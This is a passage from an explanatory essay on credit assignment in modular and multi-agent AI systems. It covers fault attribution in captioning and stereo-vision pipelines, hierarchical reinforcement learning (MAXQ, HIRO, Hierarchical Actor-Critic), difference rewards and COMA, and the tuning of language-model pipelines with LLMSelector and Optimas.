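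Some failures came from the pipeline's design. For example, one photograph contained a guitar, but the detector's vocabulary did not include "guitar", and even the complete set of repairs did not produce a satisfactory caption.

Kästner and colleagues trace these difficulties to missing specifications. They compare the captioning system with a tax program that calculates income, then deductions, then prints a return. If the deductions are wrong only because the income was wrong, the fault is in the income module. An engineer can establish this by checking each module's result against the rules for its input. No such rules determine which 500 sentences a language model should produce from "teddy", "bear" and "glasses".

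Repairing one part of an ordinary program can also make a particular output worse, as repairing M2 alone would have done in the arithmetic circuit. But an engineer could then check A2 against the specification of an adder and see that it is faulty. After the teddy-bear repair, an engineer has no comparable way to decide whether the language model was wrong to add a person or the reranker should have rejected the sentence.

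Kästner and colleagues see this difficulty in ordinary software too. Most ordinary software has informal or incomplete specifications, and modules that work separately can conflict when engineers combine them. Their standard example is a telephone system in which call forwarding and call waiting both respond to a call on a busy line. Engineers handle such conflicts by adding coordinating logic, such as a rule that one feature takes priority. Kästner and colleagues suggest that the reranker may have learned similar logic. If the language model often invents people, for example, the reranker could learn to give lower scores to captions that mention a person. That would be a reason to retest the reranker after every repair to an earlier module.

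### Better modules that make the whole worse

The crowdworkers' corrections simulate nearly perfect modules, whereas engineers can usually make a module only slightly better. *Fixes That Fail* shows how much this difference can matter, using a system that detects cars and pedestrians from a pair of side-by-side cameras. One module estimates disparity, which is how far each point shifts between the two images. The system converts disparity into distance and builds a three-dimensional picture of the scene. Separate detectors then search this picture for cars and pedestrians.

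The researchers replaced the disparity module with one that they had trained towards a different objective, which lowered its average error from 1.28 to 1.21. They also retrained the detectors to work with it. The following scores are average precision on a scale of 0 to 100, where higher is better, for one of the two detector designs they tested:

| Detector | Original disparity module | Improved disparity module | True disparities |
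|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
| Pedestrians | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |

Substituting the true disparities raises the car score by 28 points, which strongly favors working on the disparity module. But the better disparity module lowered the scores for both cars and pedestrians. With the other detector design, the car score fell by about a point and the pedestrian score barely changed.

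The researchers think that the two scores fell for different reasons. The new disparity module had a lower average error and was more accurate within 20 metres, but it was less accurate further away, where most of the cars were. The pedestrian test counted only people within 20 metres, so the new module should have helped. However, the pedestrian detector had also trained on distant people, and the new module made their outlines noisier. The researchers fixed this by training the detector only on nearby pedestrians, after which the new disparity module raised its score from 30.53 to 34.20.

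*Fixes That Fail* describes later modules that are too simple, or have too little training data, to use a better input. It also describes improvements that remove information the later module needs. Suppose a later module combines the outputs of two classifiers that make different mistakes. If engineers replace the less accurate classifier with a copy of the other, the later module receives the same output twice and may do worse than before.

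Nushi and colleagues also suggest testing imperfect repairs by feeding in only some of the workers' corrections. But leaving out corrections at random would not have predicted the drop in the car score, because the new disparity module's errors were concentrated at long range. The imperfect repair would have to make the same kinds of errors as the module that the engineers can build.

### Warning signs in the record

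The data from human corrections can also be used to predict which captions will fail, as Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz (2018) did in *Towards Accountable AI*. Their method, Pandora, groups photographs by subject and trains decision trees, which make predictions through a series of simple questions. Some trees use the content of the photograph, and others use the quality or confidence of each module's output.

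Captions were satisfactory for all the photographs in the vegetables group but for only 45.5% of those in the group labelled "man". The detector reported a cat in 20% of the photographs, although only 3.8% contained one. The presence of "cat" on the detector's word list helped to predict whether a caption would satisfy people. A detector confidence of 0.92 or less for the words in the final caption was another warning sign.

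Trees that used only the system's own signals were right about 78% of the time, compared with 57.8% for always guessing "satisfactory". Individual workers agreed with the majority verdict 84% of the time. Once trained, these trees can flag a doubtful caption without anyone correcting a module. But a signal that predicts failure well doesn't necessarily cause it. The detector may report a nonexistent cat mainly in confusing photographs that the other modules also handle badly. If so, removing "cat" from the list would not fix the caption.

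### Checking each module against itself

*SETA* avoids human corrections by checking how each module's output changes when the input changes. For example, adding fog to a photograph of a railway should not make an object detector report new objects, and it should not change a classifier's reading of a speed sign. Software engineers call such rules metamorphic relations, and can test them without knowing the right answer for either the original photograph or the foggy one.

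For an original image *x* and an altered version *x*′, let *S*ᵢ be 1 if module *i* satisfies all its rules and 0 if it breaks any. The system passes the test only if every module does. The failure contribution of module *i* is

FCᵢ = (failed tests in which *S*ᵢ = 0) / (all failed tests),

and its share of the blame is

αᵢ = FCᵢ / Σⱼ FCⱼ,

where the sum runs over all the modules. Suppose that 100 tests fail, and that the detector breaks a rule in 80 of them and a classifier in 40. Their failure contributions are 0.8 and 0.4, so the detector gets two thirds of the blame and the classifier one third.

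This method counts a test as failed whenever any module breaks a rule, even if the system's final output is right. The number of failed tests appears in every FC, so it cancels out of αᵢ, leaving the number of tests in which module *i* broke a rule divided by the sum of these counts over all modules. The weights therefore measure how often each module is inconsistent, but not whether the inconsistency affected the final result.

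*SETA*'s published algorithm can blame the wrong module. When a test fails, it also adds to the count of any module that ran on only one of the two images. Suppose fog makes the detector miss a speed sign, so the system never calls the speed-sign classifier on the foggy image. If the test fails for any reason, the classifier's count goes up, even though the detector made the error.

The main test used a vision system for a railway maintenance vehicle. It has an object detector and five classifiers that examine particular objects, for example to read the limit on a speed sign. The researchers took images from a dataset of scenes viewed from trains and added simulated weather, blur and noise. The system called only two of the classifiers during the tests. These are four of the ten published sets of weights:

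| Alteration | Detector | Speed-sign classifier | Main-signal classifier | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 1.05 |
| Fog | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Snow | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| Impulse noise | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.013 | 0.103 |

Each row should add up to 1 under the formula, so the sizes of the weights are hard to interpret. Their order is the same for all ten alterations, with the detector highest and the main-signal classifier lowest. But the detector runs on every image, while the classifiers run only when the system calls them, so the detector has more chances to break a rule.

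The rules also miss some serious faults. They require any object the detector finds in the altered image to appear in its original output too, with the same label and nearly the same box. A detector that found nothing in fog would therefore pass, which would be dangerous on a railway vehicle. A module that makes the same mistake on both images would also pass.

As a check, the researchers applied *SETA* to three image classifiers that vote on an answer. It estimated each classifier's accuracy to within two percentage points. Its estimates ranked the wrong classifier lowest, though the two least accurate were almost tied, at 79.84% and 80.00%. The classifiers do not pass results to one another, so this check could not show whether the method correctly identifies the source of errors that spread between modules.

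*SETA* describes its attribution as "correlational, not causal". Suppose fog makes the detector draw its box in the wrong place, and the speed-sign classifier then misreads the badly cropped sign. Both modules have broken a rule, so both counts go up. The counts would be the same if the fog had also blurred the sign so badly that the classifier would have misread it even with a perfect box. To distinguish these cases, an engineer could crop the foggy image using the box from the clear one and rerun the classifier on it. If the classifier now reads the sign correctly, the misplaced box was a but-for cause of the misreading. This substitution test uses the detector's own output on the clear image in place of the crowdworkers' correction.

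Nilayam and Nayak (2026), in *QUIVER*, combine records with forced changes in this way. They use ordinary traces from language-model pipelines to estimate how strongly a change in one module's output carries over to the next. For one of the pipelines, they then checked the estimates by altering the outputs of early modules in 3,183 pairs of runs. On the two links in that pipeline where changes grew on average, most changes shrank, but between 12% and 23% grew by more than half, and the most extreme grew about sevenfold. The average hid this split, much as the captioning averages can hide opposite interactions. The measurements cover only the size of a change, so an engineer still has to find out whether the new output is better or worse.

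## Controllers trained on one shared reward

The captioning system's modules were trained separately. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, several modules often learn together from one reward for the whole system. The training process, rather than a person, must then determine which modules to adjust and in which direction, because nobody can correct outputs by hand over millions of steps. If it attributes a failure to the wrong module, it makes a good module worse.

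### A taxi that runs out of fuel

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) describes a way to train a controller organised like a computer program with subroutines. The example is a simulated taxi on a grid of 25 squares. A passenger waits at one of four marked places and wants to travel to one of the four. The controller loses 1 point for each action and 10 for trying to pick up or put down the passenger in the wrong place, and it earns 20 for a delivery. The root controller calls two subroutines, Get and Put, to fetch and deliver the passenger. Both call Navigate, which drives the taxi to a given place by moving one square at a time north, south, east or west.

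MAXQ splits its estimate of future reward along the same lines. The value to module *i* of calling module *a* in situation *s* is

*Q*(*i*, *s*, *a*) = *V*(*a*, *s*) + *C*(*i*, *s*, *a*),

where *V*(*a*, *s*) is the expected reward while *a* runs, and *C*(*i*, *s*, *a*) is the expected reward from the end of *a* until *i* has finished its own task. Suppose the taxi is one square south of the passenger, whose destination is seven moves from the pick-up point. The delivery is worth 10 points in total, which MAXQ divides as follows:

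| Module | What the estimate covers | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Move north | The move itself | −1 |
| Navigate | Anything left to do after the move | 0 |
| Get | Picking up the passenger after Navigate ends | −1 |
| Root | Seven moves, putting the passenger down, and the 20 points | 12 |
| Total | | 10 |

A detour on the way to the passenger would lower the value of Navigate but leave the root's 12 points unchanged, because the taxi would still reach the pick-up point.

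Dietterich then adds a fuel tank. Each move uses one unit of fuel, and the taxi can refuel at a filling station. If the taxi runs out before delivering the passenger, it loses 20 points and the trial ends. The penalty always comes during a move, when Navigate is in control. But Navigate may have taken the shortest route to its assigned destination, and the mistake may have been the root's decision to send the taxi there without refuelling first.

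In MAXQ, the single moves at the bottom of the hierarchy hold all the information about rewards, so the penalty would count against a move such as "north". Dietterich wants Navigate to ignore the fuel level, since the best route doesn't depend on it. But then the same move from the same square would sometimes lose 1 point and sometimes far more, and nothing in Navigate's inputs would explain the difference. He calls this the hierarchical credit assignment problem.

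Giving Navigate the fuel level would make the penalty predictable, but it would lose much of the benefit of MAXQ, which comes from letting each module ignore information it does not need. In the original taxi task, ignoring that information cuts the number of values to learn from 3,000 to 632. Dietterich also tested a version without fuel in which steering was unreliable and passengers sometimes changed their destination. MAXQ reached the best behaviour its hierarchy allowed after about 40,000 steps, and an ordinary learner with no hierarchy needed about twice as many to do as well. When the modules could not ignore anything, MAXQ learned more slowly than the ordinary learner.

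Dietterich's solution is for the programmer to divide the reward by hand:

*R*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) = Σᵢ *R*(*i*, *s*′ | *s*, *a*),

where *R*(*i*, *s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the part of the reward that module *i* must account for when action *a* leads from situation *s* to *s*′. The moves keep their ordinary cost of 1 point, and the root takes the whole penalty of 20. Dietterich found this kind of division straightforward in every problem he had studied, and he left an algorithm that could do it automatically to future research.

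The division assigns responsibility by a fixed rule, regardless of what caused the failure in a particular run. If Navigate wastes ten units of fuel on a detour and the taxi then runs out, Navigate is a but-for cause, because a better route would have saved the trip. The root still loses the 20 points, and Navigate loses points only for the extra moves.

The designer must also decide which subroutines exist, which may call which, when each one ends, how good each possible ending is, and what information each may ignore. Mistakes in these choices can make the system perform badly even when every module does its job. In another of Dietterich's examples, a robot must leave a room by one of two doors and reach a goal in the next room. The upper door is two moves from the goal and the lower door is six. A module called Exit earns the same reward for using either door, so it learns to take the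 nearer one. From some squares, this makes the whole trip longer than necessary, even though each module is optimal for its own task given the modules below it. The designer could fix this by making the upper door worth −2 and the lower door −6 to Exit, but would need to know in advance how far each door is from the goal.

### A bad goal or a bad worker

Later systems let the higher controller invent the subtasks. A manager chooses a goal, and a worker chooses the actions to reach it. Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, trained a system of this kind, HIRO, to control a simulated four-legged robot that they call an ant. At fixed intervals, the manager specifies how the position of the ant's body and limbs should change. The worker's reward at each step is

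*r* = −‖*s*ₜ + *g*ₜ − *s*ₜ₊₁‖,

where *s*ₜ is the ant's position before the step, *g*ₜ is the change the manager asked for, and *s*ₜ₊₁ is the position after the step. The closer the ant gets to the requested position, the higher the reward. Only the manager receives the reward for the task itself.

The goal is therefore a specification for the worker. If the worker reaches every goal and the ant still fails the task, the manager chose bad goals. But if the manager asks for five metres forward and the ant moves only two, both rewards are low whether a wall is in the way or the worker has not yet learned to walk properly.

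The problem gets worse when the manager learns from old records. HIRO reuses stored experience many times because new experience is slow to collect on a real robot. An early record might show that the manager set a goal five metres away, the ant moved two metres, and the task earned no reward. After more training, the worker may be able to walk the full five metres, so the record is out of date. The manager could still learn from it to avoid a good goal that the worker can now reach.

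HIRO corrects the record by changing the goal in it. It looks for the goal that would make the present worker most likely to take the recorded actions, by maximising

−½ Σᵢ ‖*a*ᵢ − μ(*s*ᵢ, *g̃*ᵢ)‖²,

where *a*ᵢ is a recorded action, and μ(*s*ᵢ, *g̃*ᵢ) is what the present worker would do in the same situation if it had the new goal. HIRO tries only ten candidates: the original goal, the movement that the ant actually made, and eight random variations on that movement. In the example, it might replace "five metres forward" with "two metres forward". The record then correctly shows that moving two metres forward from that point earned nothing. This relabelling prevents the manager from taking the blame for an old worker's errors, but it does not establish whether the original cause was a wall or poor walking.

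Nachum and colleagues tested HIRO on four tasks. The ant had to gather apples and avoid bombs, walk through a maze, push a block out of its way, or push a block into a gap and cross over it. The scores below are success rates, except for gathering, where each apple adds 1 point and each bomb subtracts 1. They come from the best policy found in 10 million steps, averaged over ten trials.

| Task | HIRO | Best of the six alternatives |
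|---|---|---|
| Gather | 3.02 | 1.92 |
| Maze | 0.99 | 0.16 |
| Push | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| Fall | 0.66 | 0.07 |

Relabelling accounts for only part of this. Without it, HIRO still learned fairly well and fell far behind the full version only on the two tasks with blocks. Using goals that anyone can check seems to matter more. When Nachum and colleagues instead expressed the goals in a representation that the system had to learn, as an earlier method had done, it scored 0.03 on gathering and zero on the other tasks. They wrote this version themselves because the earlier method's official code was not available.

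They also tried training the worker first and then freezing it, which removes the problem of outdated records. This worked better than HIRO on gathering but worse on the other three tasks, where the worker has to learn new movements as the ant reaches new parts of the environment.

### Testing whether a goal is possible

*Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and colleagues, 2017) instead trains the manager as if the worker were already perfect, a method it calls Hierarchical Actor-Critic. If the manager requests position A and the worker ends up at B, the stored record lists B as the request. The manager then learns what reward it would have received for requesting B from a worker that could reach it. The reward is 0 for a request that reaches the final goal and −1 for any other, so the manager learns to use as few requests as possible. In effect, the training process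 runs a substitution test on the stored record, without needing a better worker.

However, the manager would then learn only about positions that the worker has reached. Its estimates for distant positions could be too high by accident, and it might keep setting them as goals. Levy and colleagues therefore test some of the goals. The worker normally adds random variation to its actions to discover better ones, but during a test it must follow its current policy exactly. If it does not reach the goal within *H* actions, the manager receives a reward of −*H*.

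Three kinds of request then end up with different values:

| Could a perfect worker reach it in *H* actions? | Can the present worker? | Value the manager learns |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | −*H* |
| Yes | Yes | About the value with a perfect worker |
| Yes | No | In between, and usually closer to the value with a perfect worker |

Suppose *H* is 5 and a position would be worth −2 with a perfect worker. If one in ten of the relevant records is a failed test, the manager's estimate is 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−5) = −2.3. Once the worker learns to reach the position, the penalties stop and the estimate rises towards −2. A position that no worker could reach in five actions stays at −5. The method distinguishes an impossible goal from a weak worker, but only after many attempts, and it assumes the training process can recognise when the worker has reached the goal.

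It matters that the worker does not explore during the tests. In an ablation, Levy and colleagues penalised the manager for every missed goal, including misses while the worker was exploring. This version performed significantly worse than their full method, as did a version without the tests.

A revised version of the Hierarchical Actor-Critic paper reports that the method significantly outperformed HIRO at three simulated tasks, which were balancing a pendulum, moving a robot arm and walking an ant to a target. But *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) compared the two methods' ways of rewriting records on an ant maze and found that both sped up learning, HIRO's more so. The earlier comparison could not isolate this difference, because Hierarchical Actor-Critic also uses a technique that HIRO lacks. It copies each record and replaces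 the final goal with a position the ant reached, which gives every level some examples of success. It is therefore unclear which way of treating a missed goal is better in general.

### What the team would have earned without one agent

A manager acts before its worker, and training can use that order. In many teams, though, the agents act at the same time and receive one shared reward. If ten delivery robots bring in seven parcels in total, a robot that delivered none receives the same reward of 7 as one that delivered two.

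Difference rewards address this. As *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, each agent receives the difference between the team's reward and the reward that the team would have received without it:

*D*ᵢ = *G*(*z*) − *G*(*z*₋ᵢ).

Here *z* is what all the agents did, *G* is the team's reward, and *z*₋ᵢ is the same run with agent *i* removed. The idle robot now receives 0. The second term does not depend on what agent *i* does, so whenever the agent raises its own reward, it raises the team's reward by the same amount. The subtraction also removes most of the variation caused by the other nine robots, which would otherwise obscure each robot's own effect. Wolpert and Tumer studied this kind of reward in 2001, and Agogino and Tumer developed it further.

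Each difference reward comes from an ablation, so someone has to choose what replaces the missing agent. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) considers a team of three language models, in which a planner proposes steps, a database agent fetches data and an analyst interprets the results. In the paper, the replacement can be either an agent that does nothing or a fixed reference model. This choice can greatly change the credit an agent gets, because almost any database agent looks valuable compared with one that fetches no data, but only a good one would beat a competent reference model.

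The method gives a strange result when either of two agents can do the job alone. For example, either agent might be able to sound an alarm by pressing a button, with the team earning 1 if it sounds. The table compares this case with one where a door opens only if both agents push.

| | Alarm: one agent is enough | Door: both agents are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Team reward if both act | 1 | 1 |
| Team reward if only one acts | 1 | 0 |
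| Team reward if neither acts | 0 | 0 |
| Difference reward of each when both act | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of the difference rewards | 0 | 2 |
| Shapley value of each | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When both agents press the button, removing either one alone doesn't change the outcome, so both receive zero credit even though the team needed at least one of them to succeed. An overseer who removed both as unnecessary would be left without the alarm.

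During training, one agent will usually keep pressing despite the zero difference reward, because its reward rises to 1 if the other stops. But if pressing carries a small penalty, both agents may stop at the same time. The method also gives backups little credit. If each agent's press works 90% of the time, a second agent raises the chance of an alarm from 90% to 99%, so its average difference reward is only 0.09. This value is correct if *G* is the right score. If the rare missed alarm is very harmful and *G* does not reflect this, training will tend to remove the backup.

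### COMA's comparison with the agent's usual behaviour

Calculating a difference reward directly requires the overseer to know what would have happened without the agent. COMA, which Foerster and colleagues introduced in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017), estimates this with a separate network, the critic. During training, the critic sees the whole situation and every agent's action, and learns to predict the team's future reward. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023) sets out the formula for agent *i*'s credit:

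*A*ᵢ(*s*, **a**) = *Q*(*s*, **a**) − Σ πᵢ(*a*′ | *o*ᵢ) *Q*(*s*, (**a**₋ᵢ, *a*′)).

*Q*(*s*, **a**) is the critic's prediction for the team's actions **a** in situation *s*. The sum covers every action *a*′ available to agent *i* and holds the other agents' actions fixed. It weights each prediction by πᵢ(*a*′ | *o*ᵢ), the probability that the agent would choose *a*′ given what it observed. COMA thus compares the prediction for the action the agent took with the weighted average over all its available actions, so nobody has to choose a replacement for a missing agent.

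Suppose each agent in the alarm example presses the button half the time. If only agent 1 presses, the critic's prediction is 1 and the average over agent 1's options is 0.5, so agent 1 receives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If neither agent presses, each receives 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. If both press, each receives 1 − 1 = 0, as with difference rewards.

COMA compares an agent's action with the agent's own average behaviour, which makes it less suitable for diagnosis than for training. If agent 1 has learned never to press the button, its behaviour always matches its average, so its credit is zero in every run, including those in which the alarm fails. A difference reward can expose a different kind of persistent fault, such as a robot that always blocks the others' path, because the team would earn more without that robot.

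*Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* tested its method, COMA, in StarCraft, a combat strategy game in which each agent controlled one unit. COMA learned significantly faster than other methods of the same family and reached significantly better final performance. Its best results were competitive with those of the best systems in which one controller commands all the units. According to the paper, large teams are likely to cause difficulties because a critic that sees every agent's actions is harder to train for them. The critic is also learned, so its errors can assign credit to the wrong agent.

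### Lazy agents

*Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) describes another failure of shared rewards, the "lazy agent" problem, in which one agent learns to do something useful and another learns to do nothing. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that once the first agent is useful, the risk of disrupting its work may discourage the second from exploring.

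Suppose the first agent earns 0.8 by itself, and two skilled agents could earn 1.0. While the second agent is still learning, it gets in the way and the reward falls to 0.6. The team still earns 0.8 if the second agent stands still, so it learns to do that. This is a form of masking, because the respectable team score hides the fact that one agent contributes nothing.

Difference rewards would identify the lazy agent but might not correct its behaviour. Its difference reward is 0 when it stands still and −0.2 when it makes a clumsy attempt, so it learns to keep standing still. Its reward could rise to 0.2 only after it became skilled, but the negative reward for clumsy attempts discourages the practice it would need.

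Sunehag and colleagues attribute the problem to agents seeing only part of the situation. An agent that cannot see its partner may attribute a reward to its own action when the partner earned it. They train a network to express the team's expected reward as a sum of separate values, one for each agent. Each agent then chooses the action that maximizes its own value. They report better results than with the shared reward, especially when the agents also shared a network, knew their roles or could exchange information.

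However, a sum cannot represent every team's reward. In the alarm example, the team earns 0 if neither agent presses the button and 1 if one or both do. If each press added 1, two presses would earn 2. The sum that fits best when all four combinations count equally predicts 0.25 when neither agent presses, 0.75 when only one does, and 1.25 when both do.

*The challenge of redundancy on multi-agent value factorisation* (2023) tested the effect of adding more agents to a team than its task requires. Sunehag and colleagues' method gradually performed worse and its results became more variable. The same happened with QMIX, a more flexible method in which the team's value need not be a simple sum of the agents' values but must never fall when one agent's value rises. The extra agents did not change the best achievable result, but they made it harder to learn during training which agents mattered.

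### Language models that direct other models

The same questions arise again with language-model agents. A planning model often divides a request into subtasks and passes them to workers, which may be other models or the same model with different instructions. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, notes that such a planner also decides whether to create another agent, which earlier teams did not have to do. The survey distinguishes eight levels at which a method could assign credit, from the whole team down to a single token, or fragment of text, and finds little work on the planner's decisions or on individual messages. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), another survey, compares 15 approaches and marks only two as directly addressing runs that mix different kinds of action.

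*HiPER* (2026) separates planning from execution within one language-model agent. The agent chooses a subgoal, takes several actions towards it and then decides whether to switch. Training credits each choice of subgoal with the combined outcome of the actions taken under it, and credits those actions separately. The paper shows that this gives a less noisy training signal than treating the whole run as one sequence. But it acknowledges that the value of a subgoal depends on how well the agent carries it out, so a poor outcome may still mean either a bad subgoal or bad execution, as with the ant.

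*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) adapts difference rewards to teams of language models. It removes one model, keeps the others fixed and measures the change in the joint result. It treats an agent with zero credit as redundant in that run and one with negative credit as harmful, which discourages agents from relying on others to do the work. In the alarm example, both agents would count as redundant.

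*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) applies the idea to a planner and its workers. The system answers questions by searching the web. A single language model with 8 billion parameters, Qwen3-8B, plays every role, with different instructions for each. After a run, the training process hides one worker's contribution, obtains a new final answer and compares the two:

credit of worker *m* = *R*(full run) − *R*(run with *m* hidden),

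where *R* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The researchers describe this as an approximation to the Shapley value, but it measures only what a worker adds when all the others are already present.

Each worker's reward is 0.9 times the team's result, plus 0.9 times its own credit, plus a small bonus for valid use of tools. Ignoring the bonus, there are four possibilities:

| Full run | With the worker hidden | Worker's credit | Worker's reward |
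|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Wrong | 1 | 1.8 |
| Correct | Correct | 0 | 0.9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Correct | −1 | −0.9 |

The planner cannot receive credit in the same way, because without it there would be no subtasks. Its credit is instead proportional to the average credit of its workers, with negative values counted as zero. The planner therefore gains when its workers are necessary, but this part of its reward does not fall when it calls a harmful worker.

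The researchers trained the system on 5,975 questions from MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts, and tested it on 200 others. They compared it with MATPO, an earlier method that gives the planner and workers the same reward.

| Who receives individual credit | Score on MuSiQue |
|---|---|
| Nobody (MATPO) | 47.00 |
| Planner only | 47.60 |
| Workers only | 48.00 |
| Planner and workers | 50.76 |

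The two kinds of credit seem to work better together, but the evidence is weak. Their separate gains of 0.60 and 1.00 points add up to less than half of the joint gain of 3.76. But the joint gain is only seven or eight of the 200 questions, and each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Testing both methods on the same questions makes the comparison somewhat more precise than those errors suggest. The gains on three other sets of questions, which the researchers did not use for training, ranged from 0.19 to 2.05 points. The average over all four sets rose from 30.81 to 32.56.

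Assigning credit to each worker individually nearly doubled the time per training batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds, because training had to compute an alternative outcome for every worker. The trained system used fewer tokens to answer a question, about 8,300 compared with 9,100.

After training, about 13% of the calls to workers had positive credit and 4.4% had negative credit. The rest, more than four fifths, had no measurable effect on the result. Some of these calls were presumably unnecessary. But a worker also receives zero credit if another worker found the same fact, so the method gives a planner no extra credit for having two workers check each other. In a failed run, no worker can receive positive credit, however well it did its own subtask.

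The method also reveals the least about the planner in failed runs. Suppose the planner sends a worker to look up the wrong person, and the worker reports that person's birthday correctly. In another run, the planner asks about the right person, but the worker reports the wrong date. If hiding the worker does not correct the final answer, both the planner and the worker receive zero credit in both runs. HIRO and Hierarchical Actor-Critic could measure whether the ant had reached the position the manager asked for. A subtask written in ordinary language has no built-in check like this, so the training process would need another way to judge the worker's answer.

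An example from the paper shows how a scoring error can cause a module to be blamed. The question was which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. The worker reported that Thomas Jefferson was governor and that formal parties did not yet exist, and the system based its answer on that report. With the worker hidden, the planner guessed "Democratic-Republican", a party formed only in the 1790s. The paper presents this worker as harmful. By the paper's definition of harmful, the benchmark must have accepted the guess and rejected the worker's more accurate answer, so training penalised the worker for that answer.

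## A pipeline of language models tuned on its final score

Developers often build systems from language models that they rent and cannot retrain. They can still rewrite a model's instructions (its prompt), swap one model for another or adjust a setting. In *OPTIMAS*, Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025) work with several such systems, including a pipeline that answers questions requiring more than one fact. It has a retriever, which fetches passages of text, and four prompted models, which rewrite the question, extract information, write hints and write the answer. The only measure of success is F1, which scores the final answer from 0 to 100 by its word overlap with a reference answer.

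The pipeline scores 33.80 before any tuning. The score does not show whether changing the number of passages or any of the four prompts would help. Several popular tools use a language model to read the traces and propose changes. *Graph-based Target Back-Propagation for Context Adaptation in Multi-LLM Agentic Systems* (2026) objects that this kind of credit assignment is hard to control because it relies on a model's unexplained judgement.

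### Swapping one model at a time

An alternative is to change one module, run the whole pipeline and keep the change if the final score rises, but this fails on a task introduced in *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2025). Each question gives a long table of small sums and asks for the answer to one, such as 48 + (10.9 > 10.11). A true comparison counts as 1, so the answer is 49. One module finds the right row, and another solves the sum.

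Claude 3.5 Sonnet always found the right row but ranked 10.9 below 10.11. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved the sums correctly but often picked the wrong row. Using Claude in both modules scored 0%, using Gemini in both scored 30%, and using Claude in the first and Gemini in the second scored 100%. If the search starts with GPT-4o mini in both modules, no single swap raises the score, so the search stops there. The cat application had the same problem, since its two repairs worked only together.

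Chen and colleagues' method, LLMSelector, avoids this problem by using another language model to mark each module separately. This diagnoser receives the question, the correct answer, and every module's input and output. It marked Claude's row as correct even when the final answer was still wrong, so LLMSelector kept Claude in that module. LLMSelector found the best combination after trying 10 of the 25. Across six tasks, it beat the best single model by 70 and 56 percentage points on two artificial tasks like this one, and by 5 to 11 points on the other four.

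The theory behind LLMSelector assumes that a better module never lowers the whole system's performance. More exactly, it makes three assumptions:

- the final result never gets worse when a module does its own task better;
- the best model for a module does not depend on which models the other modules use;
- a better model in one module never makes another module do its task worse.

The captioning and driving systems broke these assumptions, since correct repairs made some of their results worse. Chen and colleagues accept that the assumptions do not always hold in practice. Their proof that LLMSelector finds the best combination also requires each training question to have only one best combination. Because an answer is either right or wrong, this means exactly one combination must get each question right, which is rarely true. On a set of programming questions, the system scored 86% with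 GPT-4o in every module and 89% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in every module, so at least 75% of the questions had two or more successful combinations. The support for the method therefore comes from its experimental results.

Choosing the best model for each module separately can also remove useful variety. In another of Chen and colleagues' systems, three models propose answers and three more debate them. With GPT-4o in every module, all three proposers gave the same wrong answer to one question, 8, so the debaters had no other answer to compare it with. With a mixture of models, the proposals were 8, 3 and −18, and the debaters correctly chose 3. A developer who picked the most accurate model for each proposer would probably pick the same model three times.

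### A local reward for each module

Optimas instead trains a separate scoring function for each module, called a local reward. It estimates how useful the module's output will be to the rest of the pipeline. To train the local reward for the hint writer, for example, Optimas takes these steps:

1. Run the pipeline on a training question as far as the hint writer, and save the results.
2. Have the hint writer produce two different hints.
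3. Run the later modules on each hint. Their output varies from run to run, so repeat this and average the final scores.
4. Mark the hint with the higher average as the preferred one.
5. Train the local reward to score the preferred hint higher.

Each comparison is a substitution test that uses another of the module's own outputs in place of a reference output, so nobody has to write an ideal hint. The aim is for the local reward to rank outputs as the expected final score would. For module *k* with input *x*, and any two outputs *y* and *y*′,

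if *r*ₖ(*x*, *y*) ≥ *r*ₖ(*x*, *y*′), then E[*R* | *y*] ≥ E[*R* | *y*′],

where *r*ₖ is the local reward, *R* is the final score, and E is an average over the random behaviour of the later modules. Training minimises the average over many pairs of

−log σ(*r*ₖ(*x*, *y*⁺) − *r*ₖ(*x*, *y*⁻)),

where *y*⁺ is the preferred output, *y*⁻ is the other one, and σ(*u*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). If the preferred hint scores 2 points higher, the loss is 0.13. If the two hints score the same, it is 0.69, and if the preferred hint scores 2 points lower, it is 2.13.

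Optimas then picks a module at random and looks for a change that raises its local reward. The change may be a new prompt, a new setting, or new weights if the module is a model the developers can train. Optimas runs the altered pipeline on 20 validation questions and keeps the change only if the total score rises. After each accepted change, it updates the local rewards, because changing one module can affect which outputs from the other modules are useful.

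Because Optimas picks modules at random, it never identifies the faulty one. But it needs little computation to try a change, so a developer can improve the pipeline without a diagnosis.

A local reward of this kind would not solve the problem in the table task. While GPT-4o mini gets the sums wrong, finding the right row does not raise the final score, so the local reward would not favour the right row. Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, Optimas reaches a point where no change to a single module would help, and using GPT-4o mini in both modules is already such a point. LLMSelector avoids this problem by judging each module on its own task, but it needs a judge that can recognise good work. Good work is easy to recognise when the task is finding a row in a table, but much harder when it is writing a hint.

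### Optimas on five systems

Wu and colleagues compared Optimas with several other tuning methods on five systems. All scores below run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

| Task | Before tuning | Best other method | Optimas | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
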